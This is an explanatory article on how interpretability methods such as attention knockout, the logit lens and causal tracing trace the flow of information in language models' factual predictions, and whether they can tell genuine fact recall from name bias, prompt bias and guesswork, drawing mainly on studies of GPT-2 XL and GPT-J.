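# Information Flow in Language Models' Factual Predictions, and Whether It Separates Recall from Heuristics

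## What is the difference between recalling a fact and predicting it by a rule of thumb?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next word or word fragment is in a given text. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Because much of that text states facts, a model can complete many factual sentences correctly without an outside source. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, investigate how it does this. In one family of methods, they trace the flow of information by blocking chosen connections inside a model and measuring which of them a prediction depends on.

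Most of this work uses simple facts made up of a subject, a relation and an attribute. For example, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt "Beats Music is owned by". Beats Music is the subject, "owned by" is the relation, and the model should supply the attribute, "Apple".

*Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model can correctly complete with "Sweden" in several ways. The model may have stored an association between Lindgren, her birthplace and Sweden during training. A prediction based on such an association is called exact fact recall. But the name also sounds Swedish, so a model with no information about Lindgren could still answer correctly from the name alone, which is called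 name bias.

The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. A model might complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "London" and "was born in" often occur together in its training text. This is prompt bias, and it would give the right answer for Lindgren if the favored place happened to be Sweden. Name bias and prompt bias both produce heuristic predictions, which are confident but rest on surface cues. The last possibility is guesswork, where the sentence calls for a place, the model doesn't strongly favor any place, and "Sweden" comes first by luck. A slightly different wording would then produce a different country.

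A prediction can also rest on both grounds. A model may have stored Lindgren's birthplace and still respond to the sound of the name, and both would raise the probability of "Sweden".

### Why accuracy cannot tell them apart

Early research on facts in language models treated a correct answer as knowledge. In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) built LAMA, a set of facts written as fill-in-the-blank statements, and defined a model as knowing a fact if it fills the blank correctly. They considered one shortcut by including a baseline that always gives the most frequent answers for a relation. Their best results came from BERT, an early model that fills in a missing word using the text on both sides of it.

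Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) objected with an imaginary quiz in *E-BERT*. A contestant correctly answers that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French, which is less impressive given that Jean is a typical French name. The contestant then answers "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. BERT behaved similarly. When tested on five French-speaking actors, it gave the right language only for Marais and answered Italian, Albanian, Spanish and English for the others.

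To measure the effect, Poerner and colleagues removed the LAMA questions in which the subject's name gives the answer away. The smaller BERT model's score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. The score of a version of BERT that received a separate vector for each person or thing in place of its name fell by less than one point on the same questions, which suggests that most of the drop came from losing the clues in the names, not from the remaining questions being harder.

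The prompt's wording also matters. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second dataset with the same relations as LAMA, in which every possible answer to a relation occurs equally often. BERT's precision fell from 30.36% on LAMA to 16.47% on the new dataset. Its five most frequent answers to each relation still made up about 52% of its predictions, although the five most common correct answers covered less than 8% of the questions. Cao and colleagues also hid the subject from the prompt. In more than half of the relations, the distribution of BERT's answers with the subject hidden correlated at above 0.6 with the distribution when the subject was visible. Some of the fall in precision may reflect the rarer facts in the new dataset, which a model is less likely to have learned. The hidden-subject experiment avoids this problem, but it compares whole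 sets of predictions, so it cannot show that any particular answer came from the wording.

BERT is small by current standards, but name cues remain strong in newer models. In *Nationality and Region Prediction from Names*, Inoshita (2026) gave GPT-4.1-mini personal names with no other information, and the model picked the right nationality out of 99 about 76% of the time. A simple classifier trained only on letter sequences in labeled names was right 48% of the time, so a good part of the signal lies in the spelling. Some of the remainder may come from people the model encountered in training, but they may not be the people in question. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a method in which a model first recalls famous people with the same name. It finds that some errors follow the nationality of the more famous namesake, in which case the model is drawing on a stored fact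 about somebody else.

Other shortcuts depend on the relation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested recent GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions about scientists in which one detail decides between two candidates. The models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one (8.20% against 13.52% for one GPT setting), whereas a tendency to choose the more famous name would produce the opposite pattern. The paper attributes the failures to learned links between a scientist and an institution, award or field, which can override the decisive detail in the question.

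Luck is harder to observe, because a lucky answer looks like any other correct one. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), a study of two models with access to tools, addresses this by pairing hidden situations in which the model sees the same prompt, but the same answer is right in one and wrong in the other. Of 64 cases that called for evidence, 21 ended with an answer that the visible information did not support. Ten of these answers were wrong, and the other eleven were right and would have counted as successes in an accuracy score.

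Asking the same question in different words is a partial remedy. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) extended LAMA's prompts into ParaRel, a set of 328 paraphrased sentence patterns for 38 relations. The larger BERT model chose the right attribute in 48.1% of cases with the original wording, but was right on every paraphrase in only 29.5%. Paraphrasing exposes many guesses, but it does less against name bias, since "Lindgren" sounds equally Swedish in every paraphrase.

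Like a right answer, a wrong one doesn't settle whether a model has stored a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 hard-to-guess facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could reproduce it in roughly its original context, and as known only if the model could answer several differently worded questions about it, including questions that ask for the subject instead of the attribute. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them.

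Whether a model recalls a fact can also depend on which name the question uses. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may answer a question about "Pelé" and fail when the same question uses "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". A model whose answer changes with the name is therefore not necessarily using a heuristic.

### Why the difference matters

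Heuristics fail on exceptions. People migrate, families mix, and a name such as "Lee" is common in several countries. A model that relies on names will be right about most people but confidently wrong about Daniel Ceccaldi, and a user can't tell from a high average score whether a particular answer is wrong.

Interpretability research has a further problem, because researchers who want to explain how a model recalls facts usually collect prompts that it completes correctly and average their measurements over all of them. The standard source is CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that Meng, Bau and colleagues built on ParaRel to test edits to a model's stored facts (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022). For GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the usual sample is 1,209 correctly completed prompts.

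Saynova and colleagues found 510 prompts in this sample whose answers a heuristic could explain, most often prompt bias. About 365 prompts, some of them among the 510, concerned subjects with so few Wikipedia readers that the model had probably not memorized the fact. About 478 prompts had neither problem, so fewer than half of the prompts in a standard sample for studying recall are good candidates for recall. These counts are estimates, since a cue can be present without the model using it.

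An average over prompts that mix recall and heuristics can easily mislead. Suppose blocking a path inside the model lowers the probability of the right answer by 90% when the model recalls a fact, and by 10% when it relies on a name. In an even mixture the average is 50%, which describes neither process. To avoid this, Saynova and colleagues sorted prompts into recall, heuristics, guesswork and ordinary text continuation before looking inside the model.

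### What happens to a prompt inside a transformer

To trace information through GPT-2 XL, we need some idea of the routes it can take. The model is a decoder-only transformer, which reads text from left to right and predicts what comes next. It first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A name often takes several tokens. For example, "Pietro Mennea" becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token.

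From this point on, each token position has its own running vector, known as the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 of them. Every layer contains an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the running vector. As Geva and colleagues write it, leaving out some normalization steps, the vector at position i after layer ℓ is:

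xᵢ(ℓ) = xᵢ(ℓ−1) + aᵢ(ℓ) + mᵢ(ℓ)

Here aᵢ(ℓ) is the output of the attention sublayer and mᵢ(ℓ) is the output of the MLP sublayer. Because each layer only adds to the vector, the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and every sublayer output. This lets a researcher set a single term to zero and see what changes.

The two sublayers do very different jobs. Attention lets a position take in information from other positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a set of weights that determine how much position i draws from each position j. The output is a weighted sum over heads h and positions j:

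aᵢ(ℓ) = Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ(ℓ) · xⱼ(ℓ−1) · Wʰ(ℓ)

The weights Aʰᵢⱼ for a given head and position i add up to one, and Wʰ is the head's learned matrix. A mask sets the weight to zero for every position after i, so information can only travel from earlier tokens to later ones.

The MLP sublayer processes the vector at each position separately, without access to other positions. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. This can add information to that position that the tokens do not contain, such as an association learned in training.

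After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final token with every entry in the vocabulary and converts the resulting scores into probabilities. The prediction is the entry with the highest probability, which may be only the first piece of the answer, such as "Wash" for "Washington".

If, for simplicity, we treat each word in the earlier example "Beats Music is owned by" as one token, the model makes its prediction from the fifth position. That position starts with a vector for "by", which contains nothing about Beats Music. Because the mask lets "Music" draw on "Beats" but not the reverse, "Music" is the first position where the model can combine the whole name. MLP sublayers can process the vector there, but they can't move information to the fifth position. The answer can depend on the subject only if an attention sublayer carries information from the subject to "by", either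 directly or through "is" and "owned".

This constraint gives researchers places to intervene. In attention knockout, for example, they prevent one position from attending to another and measure how the prediction changes. In the Astrid Lindgren example, if the model predicts "Sweden" purely from the words "was born in", no information about her needs to reach the final token. If it relies on the sound of her name, some information from the name must reach the final token, as in true recall, though it might be only that the spelling looks Swedish. It is an open question whether different grounds for a correct answer produce differences in information flow that these experiments can detect.

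## How does attention knockout show where information moves?

Researchers can use attention knockout to test whether information moves directly from the subject of "Beats Music is owned by" to the final token. Geva and colleagues took the idea from genetics, where researchers disable a gene to learn what it does.

### Blocking a path

In each attention head, learned matrices turn the vector at every position into two shorter vectors, a query and a key. The head compares the query of position i with the key of each position j, and the better they match, the more information i takes from j. For one head in one layer, the calculation is:

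sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √(d/H) + Mᵢⱼ

Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₙ exp(sᵢₙ)

The first line gives a score for each pair of positions, where d is the length of the running vector and H is the number of heads. GPT-2 XL has vectors of 1,600 numbers and 25 heads per layer, so it divides each match by 8. The second line, called the softmax, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.

The mask Mᵢⱼ is normally 0 if j is at or before i, and −∞ if j comes after i. Since exp(−∞) is zero, later positions get no weight.

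Attention knockout uses the same mask. To stop the final token from attending to the subject, the researcher sets the mask entry for that pair of positions to minus infinity in every head of the layer. The model's parameters stay the same and all other connections stay open. *Back to the Question* (2026) applies the same change to models that take images as well as text as input, to test whether distracting images cause errors through particular routes.

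Suppose "Beats Music" counts as a single position, and one head at the final token, "by", gives it a score of 2, "owned" a score of 1, and "is" and "by" itself a score of 0. The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 1, which add up to 12.11. Dividing each by the total gives the normal weights. Blocking the subject sets its exponential to zero, which lowers the total to 4.72.

| Position | Score | Normal weight | Weight with the subject blocked |
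|---|---|---|---|
| Beats Music | 2 | 0.61 | 0 |
| owned | 1 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| is | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| by | 0 | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The remaining weights grow because they must still add up to one. In this example, each becomes about 2.6 times as large, so the final token loses the information from "Beats Music" and also receives much more from "owned" than usual. If the subject had started with a weight of only 0.05, the other weights would have grown by about 5%. A researcher can avoid this side effect by leaving the weights unchanged and setting the information that the subject sends to zero. Geva and colleagues regard the two methods as equivalent for blocking information, although the other positions contribute different amounts under each.

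Attention knockout needs a separate weight for every pair of positions, and some recent models have layers without these weights. Jumle (2026), in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, could use the method on Qwen2.5-1.5B but not on the newer Qwen3.5-2B. Some of the newer model's layers combine all past tokens into a single state, so they have no connection between individual positions to remove.

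### Choosing the layers

Blocking attention at one layer is rarely enough, since the final token may be able to get the same information from the subject a layer earlier or later. Geva and colleagues therefore block a window of neighboring layers, nine for GPT-2 XL and five for GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). In both models, the window covers a little under a fifth of the depth.

For GPT-2 XL, a window centered on layer 20 covers layers 16 to 24. After measuring the effect, the researchers move the window up by one layer and run the prompt again. They do this separately for the final token's attention to the subject, to the other words in the prompt and to itself. With 48 layers and three sets of positions, each prompt requires 144 blocked runs and one normal run.

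Each group of positions has a curve showing how much the prediction worsens when the window is at each depth. If the prediction worsens around layer 30 on the subject's curve, the final token gets information it needs directly from the subject near that layer. Geva and colleagues could therefore compare the layers at which information about the subject and about the relation reaches the final token.

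A wider window produces a larger drop but gives a less exact location. Geva and colleagues tried widths from 1 to 21 layers and found broadly the same pattern, except that in GPT-2 XL, blocking attention to the relation's words in a single layer barely changed the prediction. This suggests that the final token collects this information over several layers.

Attention knockout blocks only the direct path. Even if the final token can't attend to "Beats Music", it can still attend to "owned", which may have picked up information about the company in an earlier layer. This leakage is one of several weaknesses that can hide or exaggerate a path's importance.

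A drop is also hard to interpret without a comparison, because every knockout disturbs the model somewhat. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), a study of how a model links options to their names and descriptions, uses windows of four layers and includes control experiments that block other kinds of connections in the same layers. An equivalent control for factual prompts would check that blocking the subject causes a larger drop than blocking another position in the same layers.

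### Measuring the drop

The usual measure is the relative change in the probability of the token that the model predicted in its normal run:

relative change = (blocked probability − normal probability) / normal probability

If the probability of "Apple" falls from 0.50 to 0.20, the relative change is −0.30 / 0.50, a drop of 60%. If the probability of the answer to another prompt falls from 0.020 to 0.012, the relative drop is 40%. The first drop is 30 percentage points and the second is 0.8.

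This choice affects any average. The mean of the two relative drops is 50%, and both prompts count equally. Averaging the probabilities first would give a fall from 0.26 to 0.106, a drop of 59%, and the confident prompt would determine nearly all of it. Relative change is better for comparing confident predictions with hesitant ones, but a probability can't fall by more than 100% and can rise by much more. An answer that goes from 0.02 to 0.06 has risen by 200%, and a few prompts like that can cancel out many real drops.

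A large drop doesn't necessarily change the answer either. At 0.20, "Apple" may still be the most likely next token if the model spreads the remaining probability over hundreds of others.

### Switching off a sublayer

Sublayer knockout can show what an MLP sublayer contributes, which attention knockout can't do because MLPs don't move information between positions. A researcher sets either the attention output aᵢ(ℓ) or the MLP output mᵢ(ℓ) to zero and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

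Geva and colleagues do this at the subject's last token for ten consecutive layers at a time, separately for the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses blocks of five layers to compare GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

Setting a component's output to zero can hurt a prediction for several reasons. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a model processing "The Colosseum is in" has to represent, among other things, that the text is English, that it concerns a particular landmark and that it calls for a location. Removing a component may disrupt any of these. Heimersheim and Nanda also note that zero has no special meaning inside the model, and consider it slightly better to substitute the component's average output over many prompts.

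### Reading a vector as words

After switching off a sublayer, a researcher can measure the probability of the final answer, as before, but Geva and colleagues wanted to know how much information about the subject remained at the subject's last token. This requires a way to read a vector from the middle of the model.

They used the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). GPT-2 computes its final scores, or logits, by multiplying the last layer's vector at the final token by a matrix. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer. The highest-scoring tokens show roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

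The post gives the example of a sentence cut off after "We train GPT-3, an aut". In the middle layers, the top prediction is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor". Later layers replace it with the correct "oregressive". In general, the earliest layers often produce nonsense, the middle layers produce suitable kinds of words, and the final answer often appears well before the last layer.

The logit lens isn't guaranteed to work, because a model doesn't have to use the same code in its middle layers as at its output. It works in GPT-2 partly because each layer only adds to the running vector, so the code tends to stay similar from one layer to the next. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example passage where the lens produces nothing interpretable in GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. When a word is missing from the lens's output, the information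 may be absent, or the model may represent it in a form the lens can't read.

### Counting extractions

The logit lens can also be applied to the output of a single sublayer instead of the whole running vector. Geva and colleagues use this to find out where the answer first enters the final token's position. For each prompt, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model normally and record the token it predicts.
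2. Take the output that one attention sublayer adds at the final token.
3. Multiply that output by the vocabulary matrix and find the highest-scoring token.
4. Count an extraction if this token is the same as the model's prediction.

The sublayer's extraction rate is the share of prompts for which this happens. The same procedure gives a rate for each MLP sublayer.

Suppose the attention output in layer 30 ranks the model's answer first for 3 out of 10 prompts, so the extraction rate for that layer is 30%. If layer 34 does the same for three other prompts, its rate is also 30%, but the share of prompts with an extraction in at least one of the two layers is 60%. Geva and colleagues report both kinds of figure, so readers need to check which one a percentage refers to.

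The extraction rate compares a sublayer's output with the model's answer rather than the correct one, so it works equally well for false answers. It is also strict, because an answer ranked second doesn't count. For guesses, Saynova and colleagues therefore also counted cases where the answer was among the top three or top ten tokens.

Unlike a knockout, measuring the extraction rate leaves the model's computation unchanged, so it can't establish that the prediction depended on a particular sublayer. An attention output may rank "Apple" first and still be too small to affect the final scores. Geva and colleagues partly address this by blocking the final token's attention to certain positions and counting how many extractions remain.

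### Restoring a damaged prediction

Before attention knockout, Meng and colleagues had studied factual predictions with causal tracing, which works in the opposite direction. It first damages the prediction and then tests which internal states can repair it. The method takes three runs, which they illustrate with the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle", and the researcher saves the vector at every position and layer. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vectors of the subject's tokens, so the vectors no longer identify the building and "Seattle" becomes less likely. The restored run uses the same noisy input, but the researcher replaces the damaged vector at one position and one layer with the saved clean one, then lets the later layers continue from there.

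Two differences summarize the result:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

The total effect is how much probability the answer loses because of the noise. The indirect effect is how much of that probability comes back after restoring a single state. Repeating the restoration for every position and layer produces a map of the states that can recover the prediction.

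The noise has to be strong enough to disrupt the model's prediction. Meng and colleagues set its standard deviation to three times that of the model's token vectors, and repeated each corruption ten times with different noise. With much weaker noise, the total effect nearly disappeared, leaving little to restore. Instead of adding noise, Heimersheim and Nanda prefer to replace the subject with another, such as the Colosseum with the Louvre. The two prompts then differ only in the landmark, so restoring states identifies those involved in processing the landmark rather than English or locations in general.

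### What causal tracing found in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect of about 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at the final token in the last layers brought the answer back, as expected, because the model's prediction is computed from there. More surprisingly, states in the middle layers at the subject's last token were also influential. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the loss.

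To find out which sublayers were responsible, the researchers restored attention and MLP outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final token.

Another experiment by Meng and colleagues supported the role of the MLPs. They restored a clean vector at the subject's last token but kept the MLP outputs at that position corrupted. Restoring the vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, which means that a clean vector there is useful only if later MLPs can process it. In higher layers, it helped almost as much as before. Keeping the attention outputs corrupted instead did not produce this difference between layers.

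From this, Meng and colleagues concluded that middle-layer MLPs at the subject's last token matter most for recalling a fact. In their account, these MLPs retrieve stored information about the subject, and attention in higher layers copies it to the final token.

Some individual examples differ from the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive word was "Windows", not the last word of the name. The prediction of where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the title "Madame", which looks more like a heuristic than recall. In another case, the model apparently used the word "performing" in the prompt to predict that the subject played the piano, and no group of MLP outputs within the subject's name was decisive.

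### Putting prompts on the same scale

Confident prompts have more influence on an average indirect effect, because they have more probability to lose and regain. Saynova and colleagues correct for this by dividing each indirect effect by the size of the total effect:

normalized indirect effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / |P(clean) − P(corrupted)|

Suppose noise reduces the probability of one answer from 0.50 to 0.10, and restoring a state raises it to 0.30. The indirect effect is 0.20, and the normalized effect is 0.5 because restoring the state recovered half of the loss. If a second answer's probability falls from 0.020 to 0.004 and then rises to 0.012, the indirect effect is only 0.008, but the normalized effect is again 0.5.

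The formula becomes unstable if the noise does hardly any damage. An answer that falls from 0.020 to 0.019 and then rises to 0.025 gets a value of 6. Saynova and colleagues limit the values to between −1 and 1 so that such cases don't dominate.

The total effect can be negative, meaning that corrupting the subject makes the answer more likely. This happened for 22 of the 1,209 prompts in the standard sample. A test for prompt bias flagged 18 of the 22, including prompts that ask which languages make up a mixture. If the wording favors "English" whatever the subject, there may be no recall for the corruption to disrupt.

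### Why the two methods can disagree

Attention knockout finds paths that the answer depends on, whereas causal tracing finds states that are sufficient to restore the answer, given everything else that the noise left intact. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither property implies the other.

In an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Damaging the head, the neuron or either word breaks the prediction. If a researcher corrupts both words and restores only the head's output, the prediction stays broken because the information about "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's output repairs the prediction because that output already contains the result of the earlier steps. An influential state in causal tracing may likewise contain information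 that the model assembled in earlier layers or at other positions.

Jumle's experiments on Qwen2.5-1.5B show a similar difference in a real model, although the fact came from the prompt, not from training. The model read that a dog's name was Pepper and then had to give the name. Jumle then changed the name in the prompt to Rocky and inserted the vector saved from the position of "Pepper" in the first run. This fully restored the preference for Pepper up to the late layers. Blocking the answer position's attention to "Pepper" had an effect only in the last window of five layers, where it removed 59% of the benefit of having the name in the prompt. Jumle attributes the remaining benefit to information that had traveled through other tokens. The averages cover only seven facts, and the 95% interval for the 59% figure runs from 41% to 81%.

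Redundancy can cause the opposite problem from the one in the Nobel example. Suppose a model could get "Sweden" either from Astrid Lindgren's stored birthplace or from the sound of her name, and information from each source reached the final token by a separate path. If a researcher corrupted the subject, restoring either source could bring the answer back, so causal tracing would find both. Blocking one path might change little, because the other would still supply "Sweden". The researcher would have to block both at once to see that the prediction depended on the subject.

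## How does information about the subject reach the final token?

Most current accounts of factual recall build on a study by Geva and colleagues (2023), which described three steps in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. First, MLP sublayers in the early layers add information about the subject at its last token, a step called subject enrichment. Attention then brings information about the relation to the final token. In later layers, attention at the final token uses the relation to extract the answer from the subject's vector. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) still treat a version of this as the "canonical picture", but add that later research found several mechanisms working together at the subject, the relation and the final token.

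The 2023 study used only prompts that the model completed correctly. Geva and colleagues collected them using a procedure from Meng and colleagues. They let the model continue a sentence from CounterFact, kept the text if the right answer came before any other capitalized word, and cut the text off just before the answer. This gave the standard 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J, some of which include words that the model wrote.

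### The relation arrives before the subject

In the first experiment, Geva and colleagues blocked the final token's attention to different parts of the prompt, a method called attention knockout. Blocking attention to the words outside the subject, which express the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%, with the largest drop in the early layers. Blocking attention to the subject did the most damage in the middle and upper layers, where it lowered the probability by up to 60%, enough to take a 27% probability down to about 11%. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the final token before information about the subject.

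A different method shows the same order for the prompt "Beats Music is owned by". Geva and colleagues measured how sensitive the score for "Apple" was to small changes in the vector at each position and layer, then multiplied this by the vector itself to estimate how much the position contributed. "Owned" contributed in the first few layers, then its influence seemed to pass to the final token, "by". The tokens of "Beats Music" continued to matter much deeper in the network. Across all prompts, the subject remained relevant until about two-thirds of the way through the layers. These are only estimates, but the method blocks nothing, so it avoids the side effects of a knockout.

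One such side effect inflates the 60% figure. In both models, blocking attention to the first token of the prompt usually lowers the answer's probability substantially, no matter what that token is. Many prompts begin with the subject, so blocking the subject often blocks the first token too. When Geva and colleagues repeated the experiment with the first token left open, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the relation in layers 5–20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The two peaks remained in the same order. The 40% figure may be too low, however, because when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, leaving the first token open means not blocking the subject at all.

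Word order could also have produced the pattern, since the relation is closer than the subject to the final token in "Beats Music is owned by" but comes first in "The mother tongue of Pietro Mennea is". Geva and colleagues checked this by separating prompts that begin with the subject from those where it comes later. Information about the subject reached the final token in the same range of layers in both groups. Blocking the relation had a larger and more spread-out effect when the relation came first, which they attribute to the special role of the first token.

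In a further test on GPT-2 XL, the researchers blocked the final token's attention to every token of the subject's name except one. The prediction usually survived if the exception was the name's last token, but its probability typically fell by 50–100% if the exception was an earlier token.

### What builds up at the subject's last token

GPT-2 XL splits "Beats Music" into "Be", "ats" and "Music", and only the last of these tokens can attend to the whole name. But "Music" comes before "is owned by", so what the model computes there can't depend on whether the sentence is about the company's owner, founder or headquarters. If the model retrieves the owner at this position, it must do so as part of a more general description of the company.

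Geva and colleagues found signs of such a description when they applied the logit lens to vectors at the subject's last token. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "armor" and "Stark". The description becomes more specific with depth. For Mark Messier, a former ice hockey player, the top tokens at layer 25 were mostly general words such as "Jr", "era" and "senior". By layer 35, they included "hockey", "NHL" and the names of several teams.

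To measure this over the whole sample, they defined an attributes rate, which they calculate in four steps:

1. Retrieve 100 Wikipedia paragraphs for the subject and keep those that contain its name in the text or in the title of the page or section.
2. Split the paragraphs into tokens and remove common words and very short fragments, which leaves a list of related tokens.
3. Apply the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and take the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
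4. Calculate the share of these 50 tokens that are on the list.

If 24 of the 50 tokens are on the list, the attributes rate is 48%. In both models, the average rate at the subject's last token rose through the layers to nearly 50%. It was much lower at the subject's first token, at the token after the subject and at the final token. For GPT-2 XL, the lists averaged about 1,154 tokens out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, so a random set of tokens would have a rate of only about 2%.

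The model adds most of the related words in its layers, but some are already present in the initial vectors that it looks up for each token. "iPod", for example, is a token with obvious associations of its own. Geva and colleagues measured the attributes rate of these initial vectors. The best token in each name reached only 19.3% on average in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. When they averaged the vectors of all tokens in the name, the rates were 4.1% and 11.5%.

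To find out which sublayers add the subject's attributes, the researchers used sublayer knockout at the subject's last token and measured the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing early MLP outputs reduced the rate by about 88%, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. GPT-J showed a similar pattern, but Choe and colleagues later found that early attention contributes more than the MLPs in Qwen-based models. The 88% drop doesn't prove that the early MLPs store all of this information. Later layers learned to work with the vectors that early layers normally produce, so removing early MLP outputs may also keep later layers from adding information they store themselves.

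There is more direct evidence of what the MLPs add. An MLP's output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors learned in training, with weights that depend on the input. Geva and colleagues took the 100 vectors that contributed most in each of the first 20 layers and read them with the logit lens. For Beats Music, the top tokens of one layer-20 vector included "Technologies", "Technology", "Apple", "iPod", "iOS" and "cloud". So the answer to the example prompt becomes more likely at "Music" well before the model extracts it at the final token.

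However, the same vector promotes "engineering", "software" and "platform". It may represent consumer technology in general, in which case "Apple" appears because it is a prominent company in the field, not because it owns Beats Music. Other examples are just as broad. A vector for the Acura ILX, a compact car, promotes "Highway", "bike" and "truck". The researchers selected these examples by hand and didn't measure how common such examples are.

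The attributes rate has a similar weakness, because it counts related words whether or not the model has stored facts about the subject. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok", which suggests that some of them reflect the region rather than the man. A model with no information about Astrid Lindgren could produce "Sweden", "Swedish" and "Stockholm" from her name alone, and all three would probably be on her Wikipedia list. A high attributes rate could therefore come from either recall or name bias.

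In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) examined the enrichment step more closely in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They searched for the smallest set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly, and fed the other layers vectors from a different subject. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for example, they used vectors from the same sentence about Bill Gates. If the model still predicted "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary.

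Hochman and colleagues found that most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and that enrichment usually finished in the early to middle layers. This agrees with Geva and colleagues on where enrichment happens, but rules out the idea that a fact sits in one layer. For most facts, they also found at least one alternative set of layers that produced the same answer, usually with more layers and deeper ones than the set the model normally uses.

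### How attention extracts the answer

By the middle layers, the vector at "Music" contains many associations, and the vector at "by" already contains information about ownership. The remaining step is to select one association and move it to the final token. To test whether attention does this, Geva and colleagues counted extractions at the final token.

In GPT-2 XL, attention extracted the answer in at least one layer for 68.2% of prompts, mostly in the upper layers, where blocking the subject also harms the prediction most. MLP sublayers at the final token extracted the answer for 31.3% of prompts. The gap is wider when counting sublayers, since an average of 2.15 attention sublayers per prompt extracted the answer, compared with 0.38 MLP sublayers. In GPT-J, attention extracted the answer for 76.7% of prompts and MLPs for 41%.

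Geva and colleagues then restricted which positions the final token could attend to and counted the attention extractions again. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one extraction.

| The final token can attend to | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| All positions | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Everything except the subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| Only the subject | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| Only the subject's last token and itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |
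| Only itself | 32.9% | 24.8% |
| Only the first token of the prompt | 0% | 0% |

Blocking the subject removes more than half of the extractions in both models. In GPT-2 XL, blocking everything else removes about as many, so extraction by attention normally requires information from both. Leaving only the subject's last token and the final token open raises the extraction rate to 44.4%. Geva and colleagues concluded from this that the important information is concentrated at these two positions.

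The results for GPT-J fit this conclusion less well. Its rate is 34.8% when the final token can attend only to these two positions, lower than when it can attend to the whole subject and nothing else. One possible reason is that leaving only two positions open usually blocks the first token as well. The last row of the table suggests that the first token matters for a different reason from the others. Blocking it harms predictions, but attention never extracts the answer from it alone.

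In the 30.2% of prompts counted in the second row, attention ranked the right answer first even though the final token couldn't attend to the subject directly. The extraction rate can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Information about the subject may have reached the final token through another word, which would be consistent with recall. Or the model may not have needed the subject because the wording already favored the answer, which would be prompt bias.

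Extraction could also mean either that attention copies an answer already prominent at the subject's last token or that it selects one association from many. Meng and colleagues had proposed that attention copies the accumulated information. To test this, Geva and colleagues checked where the answer ranked in the subject's vector at each extraction. Its average rank there was 999.5, whereas it ranked first in attention's output.

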